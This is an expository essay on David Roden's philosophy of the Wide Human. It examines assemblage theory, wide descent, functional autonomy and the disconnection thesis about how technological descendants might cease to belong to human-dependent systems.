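# David Roden's Wide Human: assemblage theory and what it means to stop being human

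## What is the Wide Human?

The Wide Human is a concept in the philosophy of technology. It covers biological humans together with the tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals that depend on them and that they depend on. The British philosopher David Roden developed the concept in a series of papers and in the book *Posthuman Life* (2014). He taught at the Open University from 2002 to 2022, according to his CV.

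In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that a technology for making minds more intelligent than ours would let those minds make still more intelligent ones, and that a "posthuman era" would follow. Roden needed the concept of the Wide Human to explain what "humanity" such beings would come after, a question he raises in *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013). Defining humanity as the species *Homo sapiens* works poorly because no computer program has ever belonged to the species, so none could leave it. A thinking machine would be posthuman only in the sense that any nonhuman object is. A list of human traits, such as reason or language, works little better, since nobody has established which traits are essential.

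The question arises from speculative posthumanism, the wider claim that technical change could eventually produce descendants of present humans who are no longer human. This claim is weaker than Vinge's prediction because it doesn't require runaway growth of intelligence. Roden argues that it is plausible because evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and nothing about the present suggests that novelty on that scale has ended. His argument supports only the possibility of such descendants, not any estimate of when they might appear or how likely they are.

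Transhumanism, by contrast, is an ethical programme for improving human capacities such as intelligence and empathy by technical means. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls conflating the two "an egregious mistake", and the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same distinction between an ethical claim and a metaphysical one. Roden therefore speaks of "alteration" where transhumanists speak of "enhancement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Roden imagines beings who share a rich medium of thought that does not use sentences. They might lose language, and with it the kind of belief and desire that sentences express, while gaining a power that people have no name for. They would differ enormously from humans but could not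 be ranked as better or worse on any common scale.

Critical posthumanism is a movement in the humanities that criticizes a picture of the human subject. John Danaher, in a guide to the terms for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes its target as the Cartesian self, which is single, unified, rational, and set apart from the world in which it acts. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that "posthumanism" can mean either talk about the posthuman or what comes after humanism. Critical posthumanism is posthumanism in the second sense, and people could give up humanism without any posthumans existing.

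### Who and what belongs

Roden counts a thing as a wide human for as long as it both depends on the Wide Human to keep functioning and contributes at least a little to the Wide Human's operation. A narrow human is a member of *Homo sapiens*.

Roden uses the toothbrush as an example of something that is a wide human but not a narrow one. A factory makes it, it works only when somebody uses it, and it cannot replace its own worn bristles. In return, it helps people keep their teeth. A mobile phone depends on much more, including electricity, masts, software updates and a paid bill. It also contributes more, since people now use phones for much of their commerce and family life. Domestic animals are wide humans too. A pet pig, which Roden adds in the 2018 article, eats what its owners give it and provides company, and a dairy cow provides milk. Biological humans are both narrowly and widely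 human. They belong to the species by birth, and they belong to the system because they live by farming, medicine and language and do the work that keeps these going.

To be part of the Wide Human, a thing must both contribute to human life and depend on it. This excludes the sun, which doesn't depend on human life at all, and head lice, which depend on people but contribute nothing. A harder case is the wild bee that pollinates an orchard and feeds there for two weeks of the year. It contributes plenty but depends only a little, and the definition sets no minimum for dependence. The Wide Human therefore has a vague boundary, as a city does.

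Roden concedes that his account, which counts a toothbrush as a wide human, will strike some readers as strange. It seems odd because it changes what "human" means. People usually take being human to mean having a certain nature, but being a wide human means being part of something, as a sailor is part of a crew. Membership confers no dignity or rights, and it can lapse. A robot, for example, is a wide human only as long as it needs its human-related functions in order to exist.

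There is also what looks like a plain logical fault. The definition explains who belongs to the Wide Human by mentioning the Wide Human. Write W for the system, and the definition comes to this:

W = everything that depends on W and contributes to W.

Read as an equation, this sentence has too many solutions. Leafcutter ants farm a fungus that feeds them. Each depends on and sustains the other, so ants and fungus together satisfy the equation for W, at least approximately. Even an empty W satisfies it, since nothing depends on a system with no parts. A reader who did not already know which system Roden meant could not learn it from this sentence.

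We need another way to identify the system, and Roden's other wordings provide one. In a post reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he describes the Wide Human as the institutions, cultures and techniques that "reciprocally depend on us", meaning biological humans. Biology can identify those humans without reference to the Wide Human. We can then start with the members of *Homo sapiens*, add whatever stands in mutual dependence with them, add whatever stands in mutual dependence with the enlarged group, and so on until there is nothing new to add. This process includes the toothbrush early on and the machine that moulds its handle a little later, but never the ants' fungus.

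Biologists accept the same kind of circularity when they define species. On Ernst Mayr's account, the members of a species breed with one another and not with outsiders, a definition that is useful only to someone who can already point to a population. Roden can draw this comparison because he holds that the Wide Human is an individual in the way a species is, one large particular thing with a history. The circularity is harmless as long as the definition only has to test whether something belongs to a system already identified.

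However, the repair puts biological humans back at the centre of a theory that was meant to do without a privileged human core. Roden reached a similar worry through a different argument. In the 2018 article, after arguing that no theory of agency could cover every possible agent, he allows that the Wide Human may turn out to be "just another reification of 'us'".

### Why the species is not enough

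Roden gives two reasons for preferring the wide concept. The simpler one is that posthumans might not result from sexual reproduction. They could come from artificial intelligence, synthetic organisms, uploaded minds, cloning, artificial genes, or some process that nobody has thought of yet. Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, uses "narrow descendants" only for the products of sexual reproduction. Looking for posthumans only among these descendants would exclude by definition any that engineering may produce in other ways.

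This is a good argument for a broad notion of descent but a weaker one for the Wide Human itself. Someone could agree that posthumans might come out of a laboratory and still insist that the laboratory is something humans own rather than part of humanity.

Roden answers that reply with his other reason, which is that technique helped to make humans in the first place. He relies on niche construction, in which a population changes its surroundings and so changes which of its members natural selection favours. Dairy farming is the standard case. People began to keep animals for milk around 10,000 BC, on the dating Roden cites. In this new environment, adults who could digest lactose did better than adults who could not, so the genes for lactose tolerance spread, and the herders unintentionally changed the bodies of their descendants.

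The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed something similar for language. He argues that early symbolic practices created a social world in which people who learned symbols quickly had an advantage, so selection favoured brains adept at language. On his account, brains also shaped languages, because a language that children could not learn would die out. The evidence is thinner than for milk, and Roden presents the idea as a possibility.

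The philosopher Andy Clark argues that people today can multiply numbers of any size because they learned written numerals and routines such as long division, not because they have an inborn sense of number. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) gives the example of jotting down figures during a long calculation. Clark and David Chalmers hold that the jotting is part of the thinking. Under their "parity principle", a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts as cognitive outside it.

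That principle is controversial, and Roden openly relied on it in 2011. He did not need to, because a critic can reject the extended mind entirely and still accept the Wide Human. Membership of the Wide Human requires dependence, and a person who cannot do long division without paper depends on the paper whether or not it is part of her mind.

Dairy farming once changed human genes, but that history does not make a lactose-tolerant adult dependent on cows today, since she may never drink milk. Such cases do show that the human line was never purely biological, which removes a reason for treating the species as the real humanity and everything else as an accessory. To show that there is now a single system, however, we would need evidence of present dependence.

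For people and their technology to form a Wide Human, each must depend on the other, and Roden argues that they do. Cities, financial markets and naval carrier groups need people to run and repair them, much as an animal needs its vital organs, so Roden calls biological humans "obligatory" components of such systems at present. People also need the systems. Without public language, written records and the state, they could not do arithmetic beyond small quantities, criticize an argument put into words, or coordinate among millions of strangers. In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, a piece of theory-fiction, Roden adds poetry and munitions to the list. This mutual need holds between people in general and their equipment in general, and the system could continue without any particular person or object.

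Clark drew the opposite conclusion to Roden's from such facts. If humans have always absorbed tools into their lives and minds, then wiring them to cleverer gadgets continues that history, and whoever appreciates this will "cease to believe in any posthuman future". *The King of Weird Futures*, an essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, makes the same objection to Roden, on the grounds that whatever grows out of this history might be its latest stage, which leaves little reason to call it "post" human.

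Roden argues that parts of the Wide Human may leave it. If being human depends on a web of couplings between bodies and techniques, those couplings can break, and the parts can form new ones elsewhere. He grants that the Wide Human has passed through revolutions, such as the change from hunting and gathering to settled life, but he counts them all as changes within it. No part has yet undergone a technical alteration that let it function outside the Wide Human.

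This answers Clark, but it departs from the ordinary sense of the word. *The King of Weird Futures* objects that the most radical changes seem likelier to come from inside the Wide Human, where the resources are. That may be true, but Roden counts a descendant as a wide human as long as it depends on the system and contributes to it, however strange it becomes. Even an unremarkable descendant stops being a wide human if it leaves the system. He uses "posthuman" to mark this departure, which he calls disconnection, rather than how different something has become.

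### Wide descent

It remains to say what a descendant is, if birth is not required. Roden's definition is recursive: it names a starting generation and then a rule for getting from any generation to the next. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process whose cause is either

- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a mixture (the basis clause), or
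- a wide human descendant (the recursive clause).

Suppose a programmer writes a program, and that program writes another. The first program is a wide descendant under the basis clause because the programmer is part of the Wide Human. The second program is also a wide descendant, even if no human has read any of its code. It satisfies the recursive clause because a wide descendant wrote it. It also satisfies the basis clause as long as people run and use the first program, because the first program is then a technological part of the Wide Human.

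The recursive clause seems unnecessary here, and for most things people make, it is. It is needed when the first program leaves the Wide Human before writing the second. The second program's author is then no longer part of the system, so the recursive clause covers the second program but the basis clause does not. The recursive clause also extends the line of descent through any number of later generations that have nothing further to do with people.

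This definition of descent is easy to meet. A slag heap is a wide descendant because it results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the Wide Human. Roden's 2011 wording was looser still and allowed any "replicative or productive process", which includes ordinary children regardless of how much technique was involved in producing them. This breadth is tolerable because being a descendant doesn't imply that a thing is human, in the wide or the narrow sense, or that it is posthuman. If people supply the second program with electricity and use its output, it is a wide human on the same terms as the toothbrush.

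## Why does Roden call it an assemblage?

Roden calls the Wide Human an "assemblage", a term he takes from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. DeLanda took it from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose French word was *agencement*. Legun and Dwiartama (2024), in *Assemblage theory*, note that Deleuze and Guattari did not define it clearly. Deleuze came closer to a clear definition in a book with Claire Parnet, which the philosopher Daniel Little quotes in *A new exposition of assemblage theory* (2016). In that book, an assemblage joins things of different natures, and its "only unity is that of a co-functioning", meaning that the parts belong together because they work together.

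Roden defines an assemblage as a whole that is emergent but decomposable. It is emergent because it has powers its parts lack, although those powers depend causally on the parts. It is decomposable because any part can leave the whole and still exist. He also adopts DeLanda's "flat ontology", a view about what kinds of thing there are. Financial markets, one of Roden's examples, can illustrate all three ideas.

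### A market as an assemblage

A financial market can turn a pension fund's shares into cash within seconds, at a price set by thousands of buyers and sellers. No single trader or computer on the exchange can do this alone. The power is emergent, but it isn't mysterious, since it disappears if everybody stops trading. DeLanda (2002) gives the physical example of melting gold in *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy*. A single atom of gold cannot melt, and a lump of gold has a melting point only because it contains enough crystals.

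DeLanda says that "relations of exteriority" connect the parts of an assemblage. In *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006) he contrasts them with relations of interiority, which make each part what it is. Hegel thought of wholes in this way, and a part that leaves such a whole "ceases to be what it is". But the parts of a market can survive leaving it. A trader can resign and teach mathematics, and a technician can move a server from the exchange to a hospital. Both will behave differently there, which fits DeLanda's description of a part moving to another assemblage "in which its interactions are different" (quoted in Little, *Assemblage theory as heuristic*, 2016).

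When the trader moves to the school, she keeps her quickness at arithmetic but loses her power to influence the price of copper, because that power depends on other traders. In DeLanda's terms, her quickness is a property and her influence on the price is a capacity.

Other assemblage theorists think a part keeps less when it leaves an assemblage. Legun and Dwiartama hold that the elements of an assemblage have no stable core features that they keep in every new environment. They describe a narrow stone footbridge whose properties depend on the river beneath it and on people's wish to cross. DeLanda could reply that if the river dried up, the bridge would keep its weight and width and lose only its use as a crossing. Roden needs DeLanda's version because a posthuman, or one of its ancestors, must have been part of the Wide Human and then continued to exist outside it.

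In a flat ontology, a market is larger than a trader but not a higher kind of thing. DeLanda describes a world of "unique, singular individuals, differing in spatio-temporal scale but not in ontological status", where an individual is anything historically unique, whatever its size. The London stock market is an individual because it began at a certain time, has its own history and could close. "The Market" in general is not another thing above particular markets. DeLanda's book *Assemblage Theory* (2016) treats it as a reification of concrete practices, according to Little's post *DeLanda on historical ontology* (2016). Roden also draws on the philosopher Graham Harman's 2008 commentary on DeLanda for the claim that a flat ontology gives natural kinds no priority over artificial ones. Computers and legal codes are therefore as fully parts of the Wide Human as people are.

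### Species as individuals

All this is modeled on a view about biological species. The biologist Michael Ghiselin argues that a species is one large individual, and that organisms are its parts in the way that cells are parts of an organism. Philosophers had long treated a species as a kind and each animal as an instance of it. DeLanda adopts Ghiselin's view while noting that it remains controversial. A new species forms when part of an old one can no longer mate with the rest, and it keeps its identity only as long as the barriers to interbreeding last. These barriers can be imperfect. Many plants can hybridize with other species throughout their lives, so their species have less definite identities than those of fully isolated animals.

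This account does not use a list of traits. Two communities of the same species may grow to different sizes because one gets more sunlight or more of some nutrient, and neither size is the normal one. Genetic differences between organisms are not departures from a norm either, since natural selection requires them.

Roden gives the Wide Human the same status as a species. Being human in the wide sense means being part of it, so a posthuman need not lack any particular property that humans have. Roden describes disconnection in his 2011 abstract as descendants "splitting off" to form separate assemblages, as a new species splits from an old one.

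The comparison with species supports Roden only in part. It shows that a large individual can divide without any member losing an essential trait, but not that members can leave one at a time. An organism belongs to its species by descent, so a hermit who never has children is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, whereas membership of the Wide Human lasts only as long as the mutual dependence does.

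DeLanda also requires anyone who claims that a large individual exists to name the process that produces it. For species, he names natural selection, which makes the members of a population resemble one another, and reproductive isolation, which keeps out genes from other populations. Roden can point to the long joint history of people and their techniques as the process that built the Wide Human. But he names nothing that closes it off the way reproductive isolation closes off a species, which helps explain why its boundary is so vague.

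The bioethicist Nicholas Agar applies the species view to posthumans more directly. He proposes that posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created reproductive barriers between enhanced people and everyone else. Roden counts this as a form of flat ontology, since it appeals to no human essence, but he rejects it, partly because gene technology could make the barriers less important. If laboratories routinely moved genes across species boundaries, who can mate with whom would matter less to keeping populations distinct. Agar could accept that and reply that such a world would contain fewer posthumans.

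Roden's stronger reason is that Agar's test doesn't apply to anything that does not reproduce sexually. An artificial intelligence doesn't mate, whether it sorts invoices for an office or has left human society altogether, so we can't use reproductive isolation to distinguish the two cases. The test also favours breeding over engineering as a source of new forms of life, a preference for the natural that Roden calls "misguided".

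The two tests can give different results even for biological people. Enhanced people who could not have children with anyone unenhanced, but who worked in the same offices and paid the same taxes, would be posthuman by Agar's test and wide humans by Roden's. Roden keeps reproductive isolation only to identify narrow humans.

### Doing without a human essence

An essential property of a kind is one that no member of the kind can lack. If rationality is essential to humans, a technical change that destroyed someone's reason would make her posthuman. Roden grants that this view is simple and would offer a method for judging posthuman futures. He calls the method "apophatic", after the theologians who describe God only by what God is not. One would identify each route to posthumanity by the human property it removes, then ask how bad the loss would be. For example, if the capacity for moral deliberation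 were essential to humans, people who took a route that removed it might lose their moral status as persons.

Roden's main argument against a human essence is that scientists don't seem to need essences to explain biological, technical or social things. Biologists explain the forms of organisms by natural selection among particular organisms that differ from one another. An ideal human form that actual people copy more or less well would add nothing to that explanation.

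This argument works better for humans than for nature as a whole. DeLanda considers "human" one of the easiest terms to understand without an essence, because Darwin showed how to think of species as historical things. He admits that gold looks harder, since every gold atom has the same atomic number, but he replies that one could define gold by the process that forms its atoms in stars, and that a lump of gold has properties no single atom has. Both points are correct, but a chemist can still use atomic number to settle whether a sample is gold. Roden can concede that gold has an essence, because his argument only requires that humans lack one.

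Even in the human case, the argument shows that scientists can do without an essence but doesn't prove that there isn't one. Roden's disconnection thesis doesn't need such a proof. It defines posthumans as wide descendants that have left the Wide Human or descend from ones that have, and in 2018 Roden called its independence from any human essence "a feature rather than a bug".

The thesis is therefore compatible with essentialism. Suppose rationality is essential to being human. Altered people who kept their reason but lived entirely outside the Wide Human would be posthuman by Roden's definition, although they had lost nothing essential. Someone who lost her reason to a faulty brain implant, but still lived among other people and contributed to their lives, would remain a wide human. An essentialist would classify both cases differently. The two classifications are consistent as long as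 nobody uses "human" without qualification for both.

Critics object that "posthuman" makes no sense without a human essence, as Kasper Raus explains in his review of *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Posthumans are supposed to differ from us, and the critics think that only a property which all humans have and all posthumans lack could separate the two groups. Speculative posthumanism would then rest on a view of human nature that is probably false. Roden answers that the critics themselves make an essentialist assumption, that the only significant differences between biological categories are differences in essential properties. Raus finds this answer convincing.

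The example of species supports Roden here. On Mayr's account, two populations that cannot interbreed are different species, even if no trait separates every member of one from every member of the other. Roden's answer shows that humans and posthumans could differ without differing in essence. But someone who shares Raus's verdict could still doubt that leaving the Wide Human is important enough to deserve the word "posthuman", since Roden's answer does not establish this.

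A trait can also matter a great deal without being essential. Roden suggests that the capacity for beliefs that sentences can express filters who can join human society, much as incompatible sexual organs keep animal species apart. Beings who thought in some other format might be unable to take part in human society, and unaltered people in theirs. These beings would be posthuman because of that separation, and their lack of such beliefs would only be its cause.

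### Can an obligatory part leave?

Roden can call biological humans "obligatory" parts of cities and markets, even though the parts of an assemblage are supposed to be detachable, because his definition lets a part exist apart from a whole that cannot continue without it. A heart still exists after a surgeon removes it, although it no longer pumps blood and the patient will die without a replacement. Similarly, a stock exchange would stop if every trader and engineer walked out, even though those people would go on existing.

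However, a part can exist outside an assemblage much more easily than it can function there. If somebody carries one of the exchange's servers into a field, the server exists outside the market but does nothing, because it has no electricity and nobody repairs it. Roden counts a part as disconnected only if it becomes able to function and replicate outside the human network. DeLanda's theory has no bearing on whether engineers could build a server that powered, repaired and copied itself.

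The word "obligatory" describes what technical systems need from people. The systems would fail if everyone left, but that would not stop people from leaving. People would have trouble leaving because they themselves need farming, medicine and language, and a machine would have trouble because it would have to replace the work that people now do to maintain it.

A machine that left the Wide Human would still have relations with other things. Steven Shaviro (2007), in a review of *A New Philosophy of Society*, stresses that on DeLanda's account a thing can exchange one set of relations for another but can never be absolutely isolated. The machine would still need energy and materials, and would have to get them another way.

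Assemblage theory therefore removes one obstacle to disconnection. If relations of interiority held the Wide Human together, a part that left would cease to be what it was, so it would be hard to say that anything had left. Relations of exteriority remove that difficulty, but Roden accepts that practical ones remain. He compares the technologies that might cause a disconnection to controlled nuclear fusion, and holds that only a working prototype could prove them feasible.

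Roden (2011) raised a deeper difficulty for the theory in a blog post, *Flat Ontology II*. He worried that emergence and detachable parts may be incompatible. Without emergence, a market would be only a convenient label for what many traders do, and the Wide Human would be a label for an even larger collection, so leaving it would not amount to much. But real emergence may be possible only if the parts are not separate from the whole, and then they could not simply leave and join another whole.

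Human thought may be an example. In the 2012 chapter Roden cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and that this understanding comes only from sharing a language with others. If Davidson was right, a child who grew up outside every language community would have no beliefs. So although the child's body could exist apart from the Wide Human, the child could not develop one of the most important human powers.

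A modest notion of emergence avoids the conflict. A market's powers can arise from how its traders interact, and the traders can act differently inside it than elsewhere and still exist after they leave. This is enough for Roden, because disconnection requires only that relations of dependence hold the Wide Human together and that a part could break them. But a part that leaves may lose abilities it had only because of its place in the system. A machine's abilities while people power, repair and instruct it are therefore poor evidence of what it could do alone.

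## When does something stop belonging to the Wide Human?

Roden's answer is the disconnection thesis. In the 2012 chapter Roden states that a wide human descendant is a posthuman if and only if

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Suppose engineers modify a robot so that it can mine ore, generate power and build copies of itself, and it then does all this without people. The robot is posthuman under the first clause. The thesis needs the second clause to count its copies as posthuman too, because they never belonged to the Wide Human and so could not cease to belong to it.

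As worded, the second clause counts some wide humans as posthuman. If one of the copies came back, drew its power from a town's grid and cleaned the streets in return, it would be a wide human but still posthuman by ancestry. The version on page 112 of *Posthuman Life*, which Rick Searle quotes in his review on Utopia or Dystopia, avoids this by ending the second clause with "outside WH", so a descendant that has joined the system doesn't count as posthuman.

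The first clause has a gap too. A laboratory might design a microbe that needed nothing from people once released. The microbe would never have belonged to the Wide Human, and none of its ancestors would have left, so neither clause would apply. Roden's 2018 wording covers this case, since it defines something as posthuman if it or its wide human ancestors originated in the Wide Human and it now acts outside.

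The two wordings also differ on whether a thing must actually separate from the human network or only be able to. In 2012 Roden writes of acquiring "the capacity for independent functioning and replication outside the human network". Imagine a robot that could support itself but continues to sort parcels and recharge at the depot. It is still inside the Wide Human under the 2018 wording, but under the 2012 wording it may have left when it became able to manage alone, even without any visible change, because it uses the depot's electricity without needing it. The later wording is easier to apply, since people can observe what a machine does more easily than they can establish what it could do.

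The name "disconnection thesis" is older than either wording. In the 2011 abstract, Roden used it for the possibility that posthuman lives are beyond human understanding or human standards of value. He had in mind beings who do not experience themselves as lasting subjects. Liberal and Kantian ethics assume someone who can direct a life that can go well or badly for them, so they would offer little guidance about such beings.

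Roden then raised two objections to his own idea. Davidson's attack on wholly alien conceptual schemes suggests that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, though perhaps not by us. And if human thinking already relies on tools, new tools might let people understand minds they can't understand now. He therefore restated the thesis in terms of descendants "splitting off", with failure of understanding as one possible cause. By 2012 he defined the change by splitting off alone, so whether people could understand a descendant no longer determined whether it had left the Wide Human.

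### Only agents can disconnect

A phone in a landfill no longer belongs to the Wide Human, since nobody charges it or has any use for it. Usually this happens because the owner threw it away, not because of a technical alteration. But if a faulty software update disabled the phone, it is a wide descendant that left the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, so it satisfies the first clause.

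In 2018, Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect, which excludes hulks, ruins and discarded phones because they show no agency once they have lost their human function. The 2012 chapter excluded them less directly, by requiring that a thing be able to function and replicate on its own.

Under this stipulation, whether something still belongs to the Wide Human depends on what an agent is. Roden (2014) devotes a chapter of *Posthuman Life* to functional autonomy, his minimal measure of agency. 根村 (Nemura) sets out the steps of Roden's definition in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese article on the ethics of disconnection.

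Roden starts from a system that maintains itself. Its functions are the processes it needs at a given time to exist, and these processes depend on one another. In a honeybee, digestion powers flight, and flight brings in food to digest. Whatever a function requires is a "value" for it. Nectar is a value for the bee's digestion, and the bee enlists it by feeding. A system also gains functions by producing something that other self-maintaining systems need, as the bee does when it pollinates clover. Any system that enlists values and gains functions in this way is functionally autonomous.

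A system's processes must depend on one another, which excludes its surroundings. A plant cannot photosynthesize without sunlight, but the sun's nuclear reactions would continue without plants, so those reactions are not among the plant's functions.

None of this mentions beliefs, wishes or a sense of self, and a function can exist without anyone having intended it. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Arthritis lowers a person's functional autonomy by restricting what she can do, and learning a skill or getting fitter raises it.

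Something can be functionally autonomous and still depend on people. A sheepdog has plenty of functional autonomy because it gets food and shelter from a farmer and makes itself useful in return, but that exchange also makes it a wide human. Something therefore disconnects only if it is an agent and has also left the Wide Human.

Very simple agents can meet this standard. Suppose a company keeps insulin-making bacteria in vats, alters them to survive in river mud, and lets some escape. The bacteria would be posthuman, because they maintain themselves and an alteration enabled them to live outside the Wide Human. But Roden's general claim concerns "powerful nonhuman agents", and Nemura reports that the book describes disconnection as a relation between assemblages with very high functional autonomy. That would exclude the bacteria, but "very high" does not specify a threshold.

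### Must an agent be a person?

Daryl Wennemann sets the standard much higher. In *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), as Roden describes it, Wennemann takes the Kantian view that a true agent is a person, someone who can answer for their actions by giving reasons and can belong to a community bound by norms. Posthuman agents would then have to be social, and arguably use language, however strange their bodies. Roden calls this position "bounded" posthumanism because it limits in advance what posthumans could be like.

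The Borg of *Star Trek*, whom Roden discusses in 2012, illustrate the difference. They are a collective of networked drones that have each lost the personal capacity for reflection. The collective sustains itself and has great technical skill, so it has a high degree of functional autonomy. No drone is a person in Wennemann's sense, and it is doubtful whether the collective is one.

Roden objects that the social view of agency would deny agency to almost every nonhuman animal. He also thinks the view is incomplete. If agency consists in taking part in shared practices, something must determine which behaviour counts as a practice. Roden's preferred answer is that behaviour counts if a competent interpreter would judge it to be a practice, but the interpreter is also an agent, and the theory has not explained the interpreter's agency. In a 2020 interview with the journal Oraxiom, he remarks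 that Davidson seems to picture the interpreter as "a pith-helmeted fellow with a notebook", although nothing in the theory requires the interpreter to be human.

This argument exposes a gap in the social view but does not show that the view is false. But Roden does not have to refute Wennemann. A population of machines that spread without human help would have left the Wide Human even if the machines could not give reasons, and a definition restricted to persons would exclude that population.

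Kasper Raus argues that Roden says too little about the difference between an agent and a moral agent. Roden describes morally autonomous beings as reflecting on the desires and principles that should move them. Raus replies that morality also involves motivation and emotion, so better reflection would not necessarily make posthumans more moral. Roden's definition still holds, because a thing can leave the Wide Human without having any morals. But even if we know that a being is posthuman, and therefore an agent, we still do not know whether we could hold it responsible for anything.

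### An escaped pig and a slow departure

Roden calls posthumans "feral technological entities", which invites comparison with feral animals. One of his examples is a pet pig, but he does not consider whether it would still belong to the Wide Human if it escaped.

Suppose the pig gets out through a gate somebody forgot to shut, learns to live on roots and acorns, and breeds in the woods. It maintains itself, so it is an agent. It is a wide descendant, because people produced domestic pigs by selective breeding. It no longer depends on people or does anything for them. But it left because the gate was open, not because anyone had altered its powers, so it is not posthuman. Domestication was itself a technical alteration, but it didn't cause the pig to leave.

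Now suppose that a second pig escapes with the first, and that it survives its first winter only because of an engineered gene. This pig lives outside the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, so it is posthuman. The first pig is not, even though the two may eat the same acorns in the same wood.

This is awkward but consistent. Whether someone is a refugee also depends on why she left, so one person may be a refugee while another living in the same street is not. Roden needs the causal condition because speculative posthumanism concerns where technology might lead, and straying livestock are irrelevant to that. The one-sentence definition of 2018 omits the condition and, taken alone, would make both pigs posthuman. We have to read it with Roden's remark just before it that a posthuman's autonomy is due to "some technological alteration in their powers".

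Roden's thinkers without language would leave the Wide Human more slowly. In the 2012 chapter, Roden suggests that they could drift out of human society over a period that is long compared with a single life. Some might keep a vestigial ability to converse with ordinary people, and he calls this kind of disconnection partial.

The two clauses don't allow for partial disconnection, since a thing either has stopped belonging or has not. But the Wide Human has a vague boundary, so there could be a long period in which nobody could say definitely whether these beings still belonged. Roden accepts this and points out that new species also form gradually.

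A more serious difficulty is that losing language would not by itself take anyone out of the Wide Human. A dairy cow cannot pass Roden's filter, which requires beliefs that sentences can express, but she is still a wide human. If the new thinkers drew electricity from the common grid and supplied something useful in exchange, they would belong for the same reason as the cow, whatever their thoughts were like. They would leave only if being unable to converse ended the exchange and they had found another way to live.

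### Radical change from within

In his review on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle objects that radical change is more likely inside the Wide Human than outside it. He argues that disconnection is easiest to understand by comparison with islands such as the Galápagos, where Darwin saw that an isolated population can quickly become very different from its parent species. In Searle's view, this model does not suit modern technology, which develops rapidly, continuously and all over the world at once. An enclave, even one far out in space, would lack the leverage of the system it had left. Searle would watch instead for something like the Cambrian explosion, or the first movement of life from sea to land.

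Roden can reply that "posthuman" means something has left the Wide Human, not that it is strange. That reply is sound, but it has a drawback. People and their machines could change together over several centuries until nothing familiar remained, while every part still depended on the others. There would be no posthumans, because nobody would have left. Yet this future is much closer to what Vinge meant by a posthuman era than an engineered pig in a wood is.

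Biologists have a similar problem with fossils. Whether two populations can interbreed helps to separate species that live at the same time, but it cannot settle when an undivided lineage became a new species.

Change from within could still end in disconnection. If machines gradually took over maintaining one another, people would eventually stop being obligatory parts of the system. The machines would then no longer depend on the Wide Human, even though they had stayed where they were. Nemura also reports that in the book disconnection leaves open the nature of everyone involved, including the humans who do not disconnect. As for enclaves, Roden told Oraxiom that colonizing space might itself be a mechanism of disconnection, because it would test how far people can adapt bodies to other environments and might end in secession from political ties on Earth.

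These points narrow the disagreement but don't remove it. We would still need a word other than "posthuman" for a transformation in which nobody leaves the Wide Human.

### Agents that nobody could recognize

Roden's own criticism of the thesis begins with an imaginary agent he calls hyperplastic. It can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its own structure and remain an agent capable of making more. *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* gives the example of unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk. A person might need hours of therapy to be free of them, but a hyperplastic agent would find and change the relevant connections in its brain, or whatever served as one.

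Roden argues that nobody, including the agent itself, could understand such an agent in terms of beliefs and desires. He assumes Davidson's view that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. We attribute beliefs to a person by making overall sense of what she says and does, and we may always have to revise an attribution because of something else she does.

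If there are no such laws, a hyperplastic agent that planned a change to its brain could not infer what it would believe afterwards. Rules of thumb based on past changes may work for people, whose basic design stays fairly constant, but they would not help much when the design itself keeps changing. A person can assume that she will go on believing that Lima is in Peru unless she meets evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent cannot, because its next change might remove the belief. Talk of beliefs would therefore be useless to it for predicting itself or others of its kind. Human interpreters, who rely on such talk, would find it "radically uninterpretable".

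The argument is open to challenge even if Davidson is right. There can be reliable regularities without strict laws, and an agent that could redesign itself might keep most of its design fixed to stay predictable. The milk example also seems to require the agent to know which physical change will remove which memory, which the argument rules out. In 2018 Roden calls hyperplasticity "an ideal limit" that may be impossible to approach closely in a world like ours, and he uses it only to suggest that our ideas of agency may be too parochial.

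This looks like a reversal of the 2012 chapter, where Roden held that there were no grounds for thinking any posthuman would be impossible in principle for humans to interpret. He argued that only a fixed human essence could permanently limit human understanding, and that his flat ontology excludes such essences. He allowed that posthumans might still be incomprehensible to people who had not been similarly altered. But beings able to think both with and without sentences might act as interpreters, and "Posthuman Studies" could become a real field of research.

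The two positions are compatible. Roden concludes that we could not understand hyperplastic agents without abandoning the concepts we use to understand ourselves. People who had altered themselves enough might abandon those concepts. The 2018 article raises the further problem that anyone studying posthumans would first have to know which things to study.

An agent must maintain itself to be functionally autonomous. A mouse does this partly by keeping its body temperature steady, but a hyperplastic agent only has to preserve its ability to change. Roden doubts that we could recognize it as an agent, and he presents the problem as a dispute between Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla holds that there could be agents nobody can recognize, so the concept of agency covers more than our tests can detect. Charybdis finds this absurd and holds that anything we cannot recognize as an agent is not one.

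Roden rejects Charybdis's answer because it reduces agents to whatever people call agents, and human practice is a poor guide to a future that may contain no humans. But Scylla's answer leaves the disconnection thesis without criteria, since only agents can disconnect and we would have no general test for agency. In an October 2018 post, Roden accepts this consequence, holding that disconnection has no goal or essence and that we can find out what it is only by carrying it out.

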